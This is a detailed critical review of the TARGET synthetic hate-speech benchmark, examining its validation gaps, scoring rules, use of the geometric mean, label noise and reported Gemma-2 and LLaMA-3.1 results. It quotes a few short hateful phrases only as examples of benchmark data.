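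Calabrese and colleagues excluded the models that wrote TARGET's posts from their experiments, but they acknowledge that the models they tested may share training data with the excluded ones. The test posts can't be in the pretraining data of Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3.1, which both date from 2024, but PLEAD and the Dynamic dataset are public, and either may be.

A researcher could apply the remedy from the COGS experiment to targets by inventing an ethnic group, say the Velorians, mentioning in the post that they are an ethnic minority, and comparing accuracy on Velorians with accuracy on Mongolians. A large gap would mean that T1 partly measures what the model has read about real groups. The remedy doesn't work for expressions, because a made-up insult has no meaning, so nobody could say whether it breaks the rule. The closest substitute is a real insult coined after the model's training data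 ends.

A model may also have seen a combination in pretraining even if the training set lacks it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. They avoid it by giving the model the whole dataset and asking it to write a program that reproduces the data, with higher scores for shorter and more accurate programs. This suits their task, which turns strings of four letters into patterns on a grid. TARGET's designers could not have used this method because nobody can write a short program that labels hate speech.

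Unseen combinations can also differ in how familiar they are to a model. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two words occur together in CLIP's pretraining captions than their separate frequencies would predict. This measure had a correlation of 0.97 with CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images of the two things together. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of images with the most strongly associated pairs than on the 5% with the least. If text classifiers behave similarly, a comparison with terrorists will be easier to recognise when it targets Arab Americans than when it targets Nepalese people, though both count as unseen in T1.

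Such differences can change which model looks best. In one public image-and-caption benchmark, Peng and colleagues found that 79.8% of the object–property pairings in correct captions also occurred in a common training collection, compared with 41.8% in the wrong captions. A model could often pick the right caption because its pairings were familiar. When they kept only the items without this imbalance, the ranking of models changed.

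### Checks a benchmark like this needs

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and drew up a checklist for new ones. Its recommendations include defining what the benchmark measures, controlling for unrelated difficulties, verifying generated items, testing for contamination and reporting uncertainty. The table adapts the checklist to a synthetic hate speech benchmark.

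| Check | TARGET |
|---|---|
| State what each test measures | yes, each test names its unseen part |
| Score posts of the same kind with known parts | no |
| Have people check the generated posts | one expert, 800 posts |
| Measure agreement between checkers | no |
| Publish label accuracy for each test | no, only the average |
| Remove or relabel faulty posts | none reported |
| Keep the models that wrote the posts out of the comparison | yes |
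| Search pretraining data for the "unseen" parts | no, but the paper acknowledges the risk |
| Have people take the test without seeing the labels | no |
| Compare with real posts that show the same shift | no |

These gaps are common. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks included a comparison with human performance, and only 16.0% included any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. The generated part of SEAHateCheck has a similar weakness, since Ng and colleagues report that its posts did not consistently match the group and test they were written for. TARGET has an advantage over HateCheck because Calabrese and colleagues release it only on request, to people who state their intended use, which should slow its spread into training data.

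Calabrese and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough real posts with the required combinations, which is probably true for the full set of tests. A small set of real posts for one test would still be useful, because synthetic and natural tests often give different results. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* compared the rankings of six types of model on 18 splits of four compositional benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.54 between splits of human-written data and 0.19 between a synthetic split and a human-written one. The model that scores best on TARGET may well not be the best at recognising attacks on a new group in real posts.

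The checks on the labels would take much less work. An expert would have to read about 280 posts per test, or roughly 2,200 in all, to estimate each test's label accuracy to within five percentage points. Cleaning the whole benchmark with three annotators per post would take about 32,000 judgements. Röttger and colleagues collected about 19,500 judgements for HateCheck, whose sentences are shorter and much easier to judge.

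## What models score on the eight tests and how to read the scores

Calabrese and colleagues trained and tested two open models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, each in two setups. In the classification setup, the model returns only an intent, such as dehumanisation or "not hateful". In the slot-filling setup, it marks spans and gives each one a slot label, and the policy rule then derives the intent from the filled slots. All scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, but they don't report how much the runs differed.

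### Scoring a tree

Micro F1 here is the share of posts that get the right intent. Two stricter measures compare the model's whole tree with the reference tree. Production F1 is the F1 score between the two trees' sets of productions, which are their smallest links. Exact match accuracy is the share of posts for which the two sets are identical.

In the reference tree for "Immigrants are parasites", the intent links to three slots (target, protected characteristic and dehumanising comparison). The slots have four links to words, because "Immigrants" fills the first two slots and "are" and "parasites" each link to the third. If every link counts once, the tree has seven productions. A model that leaves "are" out of the comparison but gets everything else right has six productions, all correct. Its precision is 1, its recall is 6/7 and its production F1 is 0.92, but its exact match score for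 this post is 0.

People also score low on exact match, because annotators often mark different but valid words. When Calabrese, Ross and Lapata compared one crowdworker's trees with the others' for the non-hateful PLEAD posts, production F1 was 61.52% and exact match 21.59%.

The scoring rules also affect the comparison between models, because a model trained on U-PLEAD may return several trees for one post. If the post is hateful, Calabrese and colleagues count the intent as correct when any tree has the right intent. If the post is not hateful, every tree must be non-hateful. For production F1 and exact match, they score only the tree closest to the reference.

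Under these rules, returning more trees per post raises a model's score on hateful posts and lowers it on harmless ones. Suppose a model returns three independent trees per post. If each tree has a 25% chance of showing the right hateful intent, 58% of hateful posts count as correct. If each tree for a harmless post has a 90% chance of being non-hateful, only 73% of harmless posts count as correct. Calabrese and colleagues don't report how many trees their models returned.

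### Marking threats in unfamiliar contexts

For the first experiment, Calabrese and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2-9B only to mark threats, one on PLEAD and the other on a U-PLEAD sample of about the same size. They tested both on the PLEAD test set and a separate U-PLEAD sample. The scores are production F1 in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
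| PLEAD | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.02 | 76.05 |

On the PLEAD test posts, the two models scored less than a point apart. On the U-PLEAD posts, the model trained on PLEAD scored more than 19 points lower than the other, although it had seen all the threat spans in training. Most of its errors were misses. For example, it marked "should be shot" in a short, openly hostile post about one group, but missed the same words in a post that begins "I'm curious to read that some people believe" and is about another group.

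Calabrese and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't treat a threat as a unit with its own meaning, because the surrounding words affect whether the model recognises it. The example fits this conclusion, but it changes both the group and the framing, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

The difference in annotation is another possible explanation. In PLEAD, a threat inside a dehumanising or derogatory post has no label, but two thirds of the dehumanising trees in U-PLEAD (25,600 of 38,400) contain at least one labelled threat. By following its training labels correctly, a model trained on PLEAD could learn to ignore a threat when a post's main offence is something else, and would then miss many labelled threats in U-PLEAD.

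Calabrese and colleagues use this gap in PLEAD's annotation to explain why the model trained on U-PLEAD loses a little on PLEAD. Many of its supposed false alarms there were real threats that nobody had labelled. They don't discuss whether the gap might also explain part of the much larger loss when the model trained on PLEAD is tested on U-PLEAD. Scoring that model only on U-PLEAD posts with a single opinion would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of new contexts, since these posts put familiar threats in new contexts without adding a second offence.

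### What synthetic data costs on human-written posts

The other experiments use the full task. Calabrese and colleagues replaced 75%, 90% or all of the PLEAD training set with U-PLEAD posts, keeping its total size constant. They first tested the models on PLEAD's own test set, which has about 350 posts.

| Share of U-PLEAD in training | Classification, micro F1 | Slot filling, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
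| 0% | above 75% | above 75%, about 2 points below classification |
| 75% | 12 points lower than at 0% | less than 2 points lower |
| 90% | lower again | still above 70% |
| 100% | lowest | nearly 30 points lower |

The scores at 0% are far above the previous best on PLEAD, 57.17%, which Calabrese, Ross and Lapata reached in 2022 with a much smaller model. Production F1 rose from 52.96% to 69.93% for Gemma and 68.92% for LLaMA. The training data at 0% contain no synthetic posts, so these gains come from the larger models.

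Adding U-PLEAD lowers classification scores on PLEAD by 12 points, although Calabrese and colleagues write in their introduction that it causes no loss for either setup. Their claim is fair for slot filling at 75%, where the two-point drop is within the sampling error of a 350-post test. They attribute the difference to U-PLEAD's balanced data, which removes most of the links between expressions and intents. A classifier that sees only the intent therefore gets little help from any single phrase, while a slot-filling model still learns that "kill" is a threat wherever it appears.

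The share of non-hateful posts may also contribute. About 25% of PLEAD posts are non-hateful, compared with about 68% of U-PLEAD trees, so a training set with 75% synthetic posts is about 57% non-hateful. A classifier trained on it may label more posts non-hateful, which lowers accuracy on a test set where three quarters of the posts are hateful. Sampling U-PLEAD to match PLEAD's class shares would show how much of the 12 points comes from this prior shift.

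Training on U-PLEAD alone also changes the trees a model returns. For one long antisemitic PLEAD post, Gemma found the dehumanising comparison and its target when trained on PLEAD or on the 75% mixture. When trained only on U-PLEAD, it returned three trees, attached the comparison to a different phrase, and labelled the post as derogation of a Filipino girl whom the post's author only mentions.

Synthetic data helped the classification models somewhat on AAA, whose edits are meant to mislead a classifier with superficial cues. Gemma gained 5.57 points with 75% U-PLEAD, and LLaMA gained 1.72 points with 90%. Slot filling benefited less.

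### Scores on TARGET

The next table shows micro F1 on each TARGET test, in percent. The first number in each cell is for a model trained on PLEAD alone, and the second is for the same model trained on 75% U-PLEAD and 25% PLEAD. The last row is the geometric mean of the eight scores, which Calabrese and colleagues report as the overall score.

| Test | Gemma, classification | Gemma, slot filling | LLaMA, classification | LLaMA, slot filling |
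|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 50.6 → 53.4 | 56.3 → 60.1 | 50.9 → 51.9 | 53.8 → 56.0 |
| T2 | 56.4 → 56.9 | 60.4 → 59.7 | 56.0 → 53.0 | 59.3 → 58.4 |
| T3 | 59.4 → 70.6 | 75.8 → 63.2 | 70.9 → 72.2 | 68.9 → 63.5 |
| T4 | 50.6 → 52.5 | 55.4 → 57.4 | 50.7 → 51.4 | 51.8 → 54.2 |
| T1b | 24.0 → 32.7 | 20.9 → 30.9 | 24.1 → 34.5 | 23.7 → 30.8 |
| T2b | 55.3 → 44.7 | 55.7 → 59.2 | 55.5 → 47.7 | 55.9 → 61.9 |
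| T3b | 73.4 → 73.4 | 66.8 → 64.4 | 72.5 → 70.8 | 64.8 → 53.7 |
| T4b | 24.8 → 28.5 | 21.3 → 26.9 | 23.3 → 30.5 | 22.4 → 29.0 |
| Overall | 46.18 → 49.22 | 46.94 → 50.34 | 46.84 → 49.53 | 46.51 → 49.03 |

The overall score rises by about 3 points in every column. The tests average about 1,300 posts each, so a score near 50% on a single test has a sampling margin of nearly ±3 points. Many of the changes on T1, T2 and T4 are no larger than that.

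The clearest sign of better generalisation comes from comparing T2 with T4, which adds new targets to the new attacks. Models trained on PLEAD alone score between 5.0 and 7.6 points lower on T4 than on T2. For models trained on the 75% mixture, the gap is between 1.6 and 4.4 points, and it is smaller in all four columns. Part of this narrowing comes from lower scores on T2, by up to 3 points, rather than higher scores on T4, as one would expect if the PLEAD-trained models had already learned T2's attacks from PLEAD. The two tests may also differ in how many of their labels are correct.

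The highest score Calabrese and colleagues report is 51.53%, in an appendix that adds results for two more shares. They call 50.34% the best score, but it is the best only among the shares in their main table.

| Training data | Gemma, classification | Gemma, slot filling | LLaMA, classification | LLaMA, slot filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 16.94 | – | 9.57 | – |
| 0% U-PLEAD | 46.18 | 46.94 | 46.84 | 46.51 |
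| 75% U-PLEAD | 49.22 | 50.34 | 49.53 | 49.03 |
| 90% U-PLEAD | 51.53 | 50.51 | 47.14 | 47.97 |
| 100% U-PLEAD | 41.92 | 46.75 | 43.03 | 47.23 |

A one-point difference in the best score hardly matters. The bottom row matters more, because only models trained purely on U-PLEAD are certain to have had no training labels for TARGET's new parts. They score about 4 points below the models trained on PLEAD alone in classification and about the same in slot filling, so balanced synthetic data helped only when combined with real posts.

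The mixtures also contain too few synthetic posts to cover every pairing. PLEAD provides about 11,000 training examples because each post has three annotated trees. The 75% mixture therefore uses about 8,000 U-PLEAD posts, roughly 2% of U-PLEAD. If Calabrese and colleagues drew them at random, about 900 would aim a dehumanising comparison at a protected group. There are 800 possible pairs of group and comparison, so about a third would be missing. The experiment therefore tests a small, roughly balanced sample, and a larger one might give different results.

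For the zero-shot scores, Calabrese and colleagues prompted the instruction-tuned versions of the two models without any training on the task. They left out zero-shot slot filling because the models often returned the wrong format. Both scores are below the 20% that random guessing among five intents would get, but very low results on one or two tests can pull the geometric mean down that far. A model with 60% on six tests and 1% on the other two would have an overall score of 22%. Calabrese and colleagues don't publish the zero-shot results for each test, so readers can't tell whether the models failed everywhere or only on posts about hate entities.

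### Better trees, or more familiar ones

Production F1 improved far more than micro F1. With 75% U-PLEAD, it rose from 22.95% to 44.98% for Gemma and from 22.84% to 44.56% for LLaMA. Exact match rose from about 0.5% to 5.91% for Gemma and 5.51% for LLaMA, so the better model gets about one tree in 17 exactly right.

Gemma's gain was 10 to 13 points on the four tests about targets and 14 to 42 points on the tests about hate entities. The largest gain was on T3b, where production F1 rose from 8.29% to 50.02%. PLEAD has only 173 posts that support hate crimes, and only one of its non-hateful posts has a hate entity marked. A model trained on PLEAD therefore has almost no chance to learn what a tree for T3b should look like.

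Some of the gain comes from learning how the synthetic posts are built. The same two language models wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET from the same kind of tree, often by forcing an awkward fragment into a sentence. A model trained on U-PLEAD can learn to mark the fragment that looks pasted in. In the post about the Wang family, for example, the reference tree marks a fragment that is no longer a threat. The table shows what Gemma marked as the threat after training on different shares of U-PLEAD.

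| Share of U-PLEAD | Span Gemma marked as the threat | Agrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | "who are Taiwanese" | no |
| 75% | "now to seek revenge" | no |
| 90% | "predating on is my pastime" | yes |
| 100% | "predating on is my pastime" | yes |

The answer at 75% is the one a moderator would give, but it is wrong under production F1. The scoring rule also favours models trained on U-PLEAD, because it picks the best of their trees. The true gain in tree quality is probably smaller than 22 points. Blind human ratings of both models' trees for the same posts would give a fairer estimate.

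### How the average affects the result

The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₈)^(1/8)

It therefore depends on the ratios between scores rather than their differences in points. For Gemma with slot filling, the eight scores change as follows when U-PLEAD increases from 0% to 75%.

| Test | Change in points | Ratio of new to old score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | +3.9 | 1.07 |
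| T2 | −0.7 | 0.99 |
| T3 | −12.6 | 0.83 |
| T4 | +2.0 | 1.04 |
| T1b | +10.0 | 1.48 |
| T2b | +3.5 | 1.06 |
| T3b | −2.4 | 0.96 |
| T4b | +5.6 | 1.26 |

The eight ratios multiply to 1.75, whose eighth root is 1.07, so the geometric mean rises by 7%, from 46.94% to 50.34%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 51.6% to 52.7%, because the loss of 12.6 points on T3 outweighs the gain of 10.0 points on T1b. In the geometric mean, the gain on T1b counts for about twice as much as the loss on T3, because T1b started at 21% and T3 at 76%.

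The gain comes entirely from T1b and T4b. The geometric mean of the other six tests falls from 61.3% to 60.6%. In the other three columns of the results table, the arithmetic mean rises by 2.3, 1.0 and 0.9 points, while the geometric mean rises by 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5.

As in AAA, the geometric mean prevents a classifier from offsetting one bad failure, such as missing nearly all praise for hateful organisations, with high scores on other tests. But it also gives most weight to improvements on the lowest-scoring tests, and in TARGET those are the tests whose published examples look most doubtful.

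The geometric mean also breaks down when a score is zero. Gemma trained on PLEAD has an exact match score of 0.00% on T3b, so its geometric mean over the eight tests should be zero. Calabrese and colleagues report 0.50%, which fits if they replaced the zero with about 0.01%. Using 0.001% would have given 0.38%, so this overall score depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

### Tests with only one correct answer

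On the five tests with a single intent (T3, T3b, T1b, T2b and T4b), micro F1 is the recall for that one class. It doesn't measure false alarms, because each test has no posts from any other class. A model that always gives the same answer could score 100% on some of these tests, but it would score 0% on others, making its geometric mean zero. A model that only leans towards one answer can still gain on some tests and lose on others without understanding the posts any better.

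In the slot-filling results, both models marked more slots in every post after training on U-PLEAD, which makes it easier to fill all the slots of a hateful intent. Scores rose on T1b, T2b and T4b and fell on T3 and T3b. Calabrese and colleagues attribute the two falls to this tendency, which should also produce some of the gains. The scoring rule for multiple trees pushes scores in the same direction.

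On some tests, the classification models instead lean towards labelling posts as not hateful. Gemma's score rises by 11 points on T3, where every post is harmless, and falls by 11 on T2b, where every post is hateful. With U-PLEAD alone, T2b drops to 24.8% and T3b rises to 79.0%. This pattern is expected from a classifier trained on mostly non-hateful data. Calabrese and colleagues take the classification gains on T3 and T3b as further evidence that U-PLEAD helps, but only T3 improved. On T3b, Gemma's score didn't change and LLaMA's fell by 1.7 points.

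A rough correction for the tests about hate entities is to average the three hateful tests, then average the result with T3b, so that hateful and harmless posts count equally.

| Model and setup | 0% U-PLEAD | 75% U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, classification | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemma, slot filling | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA, classification | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA, slot filling | 49.4 | 47.1 |

Most of the gain on hate entities disappears on this measure. The correction is imperfect because the hateful and harmless posts use different spans, and because T3b contains known entities and known praise while the other tests contain new ones.

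Paired posts would solve the problem properly. Each post would have a counterpart that differs in one part and has the opposite label.

| Test | Counterpart that would change the label |
|---|---|
| T1b, T2b, T4b | the same praise for something harmless, such as a village choir |
| T3 | the same target and attack without the rejection |
| T3b | the same hate entity and praise without the rejection |

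A model would get credit for a pair only if it labelled both posts correctly, so a model that gave every post the same label would score 0% instead of 100%. T1, T2 and T4 already contain both hateful and non-hateful posts, but Calabrese and colleagues don't report recall for each intent, so a tendency to favour one class can go unnoticed there too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* avoided this with HateCheck by calculating missed attacks and false alarms separately.

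### How wrong labels lower a score

An expert found that 76.25% of a sample of TARGET posts had the correct intent label. Calabrese and colleagues argue that their models score so far below this figure that the cause must be the difficulty of the task rather than faults in the benchmark. Testing this argument requires knowing how wrong labels affect scores.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. Let P(i) be the share of posts whose true label is i. Let T_ij be the probability that such a post carries the published label j, and C_ij the probability that the classifier returns j for it. The measured accuracy is

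A = Σ_i P(i) Σ_j T_ij C_ij

Multiplying T by C assumes that, among posts with the same true label, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to labelling mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that under this assumption a perfect classifier scores 1 − ε, where ε is the share of wrong labels, and that no classifier can score higher. The proof also requires that, for each true label, the correct published label is more common than any single wrong one.

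The formula becomes simpler if the noise is symmetric. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines this as noise in which every true label has the same error rate and the errors are spread evenly over the other labels. With c possible labels and a true accuracy of a,

A = (1 − ε) a + ε (1 − a) / (c − 1)

The first term covers posts where the label and the classifier are both right, and the second covers posts where both are wrong but agree. For TARGET, ε is 0.2375 and c is 5, so A = 0.059 + 0.703a. A perfect classifier would score 76.25%, and one that was right 80% of the time would score 62%.

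The formula applies to an arithmetic average, so the figure to use for Gemma with slot filling is 52.7%, not 50.34%. Solving for a gives a true accuracy of about 67%. Under these assumptions, wrong labels account for about 14 of the 47 points between Gemma's score and 100%, and Gemma's own mistakes account for the other 33. So far, this supports the argument of Calabrese and colleagues.

Symmetric noise doesn't change the order of models, but it shrinks the gaps between them, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7. It also makes a test less informative. At Gemma's accuracy, about 2.3 noisy posts carry as much information as one post with a certainly correct label, so TARGET's 10,593 posts are equivalent to about 4,700 clean ones. Lam and Stork (2003) derived how many noisy examples are equivalent to a clean one in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*.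 They also derived bounds on the true error rate when the classifier's mistakes are related to the labeller's.

Simple bounds on Gemma's true accuracy need no assumption about how its errors relate to the errors in the labels. Gemma disagrees with the published label on 47.3% of posts, and in each of these cases at least one of the two is wrong. The labels are wrong on 23.75% of posts, so Gemma must be wrong on at least 47.3 − 23.75, or about 23.5%. It can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong, so its error rate is at most 47.3 + 23.75, or about 71%. Its true accuracy therefore lies between about 29% and 76.5%.

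### Why each test needs its own ceiling

The bounds apply to the average over the eight tests. They can't show that a low score on T1b or T4b reflects a hard task, because nobody has published the label accuracy of either test.

On a test with a single published label, the score has two parts. Let λ be the share of correct labels, r the classifier's recall on the correctly labelled posts, and f the rate at which it gives the same label to the mislabelled ones. Then

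score = λr + (1 − λ)f

Gemma scores 30.9% on T1b with slot filling and 75% U-PLEAD. If Gemma never gives the published label to a mislabelled post, f is 0 and the recall is 30.9% divided by λ.

| Label accuracy of T1b | Gemma's recall on the correctly labelled posts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 76% | 41% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 31% | 100% |

The bottom row is still possible even though the expert accepted 610 of 800 labels, an average of 76.25%. If only 31 of 100 labels were right in T1b and 27 of 100 in T4b, the other six tests would need to average 92% to reach that total. Gemma could then have labelled T1b and T4b perfectly. This is an extreme case, but some published examples suggest that the labels in these two tests are worse than average. Besides the "greeting-master" example in T4b, a T1b post labelled as support for hate crimes calls the Greek philosopher Xenophanes a renowned thinker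 and attributes an offensive remark to him.

The 76.25% figure isn't an upper limit for every test, either. Gemma with classification scored 77.2% on T3 and up to 79.0% on T3b. Those tests may have more accurate labels than average, but a classifier can also exceed the label accuracy on a single-label test by repeating the labels' errors. For example, a program that always answers "not hateful" gets 100% on T3b however many labels are wrong. The limit that Chen and colleagues proved doesn't apply to T3b, because every hateful post in that test has the wrong label.

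Some datasets report label accuracy separately for different parts of the data. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker has finished talking on the phone, divides its test clips by whether two automatic sources of the label agreed. The labels are 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they didn't, with a weighted average of 97.1%. A model's score on the disputed clips should be compared with the 93.5% figure. The differences in label accuracy between TARGET's tests are probably larger, because each test has its own type of tree and some trees are harder to turn into a sensible post.

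### Wrong labels that models can learn

The assumption that a model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors is also doubtful. In TARGET, a label is correct only if two language models express the intended tree, and their failures follow patterns. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong labels in the benchmarks it examined came most often from this kind of fault, where an answer counted as correct because it satisfied a construction rule. It adds that noisy examples may still be useful for training, where errors average out, but make poor test items.

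The same language models wrote U-PLEAD, so it probably also contains softened posts that kept their hateful labels. A model trained on U-PLEAD may learn to label these posts hateful. It would then match more of TARGET's wrong labels than a model trained on PLEAD, which would raise its score without making it better at detecting hate speech. This could account for some of the 3-point gain, which is small compared with the 24% of labels that are wrong.

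Errors of this kind have affected comparisons elsewhere. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. With slightly more mislabelled examples, the worse model would have looked better.

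Calabrese and colleagues could check this directly, without new annotation, by scoring all their models on the 610 posts whose intent the expert accepted. For the eight tests combined, the margin of error would be about 4 points for one model's score, and smaller for the difference between two models that label the same posts. If the mixture still led by 3 points, shared label errors would be unlikely to explain its lead. With an average of about 76 posts per test, the results for single tests would still be too imprecise to interpret.

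Some correctly labelled posts are still unfair tests because they join unrelated subjects. A model that misjudges one of them would not necessarily misjudge a real attack on Mongolians or veterans.

### Newer and larger models

Nobody appears to have published TARGET results for a model newer or larger than Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The bibliographic site researchr lists no publications that cite Calabrese and colleagues, though such lists are often incomplete. Having to request access to the dataset may have put off some researchers.

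The zero-shot scores of 16.94% and 9.57% are therefore weak evidence of how current models would perform. The closest evidence on newer models is the HateCheck audit in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, but it is hard to apply to TARGET. HateCheck's sentences are clearer than TARGET's posts, its labels are binary, and the models may have seen it in training.

A much stronger model might not score much higher on TARGET, because some of the posts are mislabelled. A model that judged every post correctly would get about 76%, and a weaker model that had learned the generators' mistakes could score higher. Above roughly 70%, differences between models would depend heavily on how each one treats the mislabelled posts. Testing a current model on a few hundred TARGET posts with checked labels would be more informative than testing it on all 10,593.
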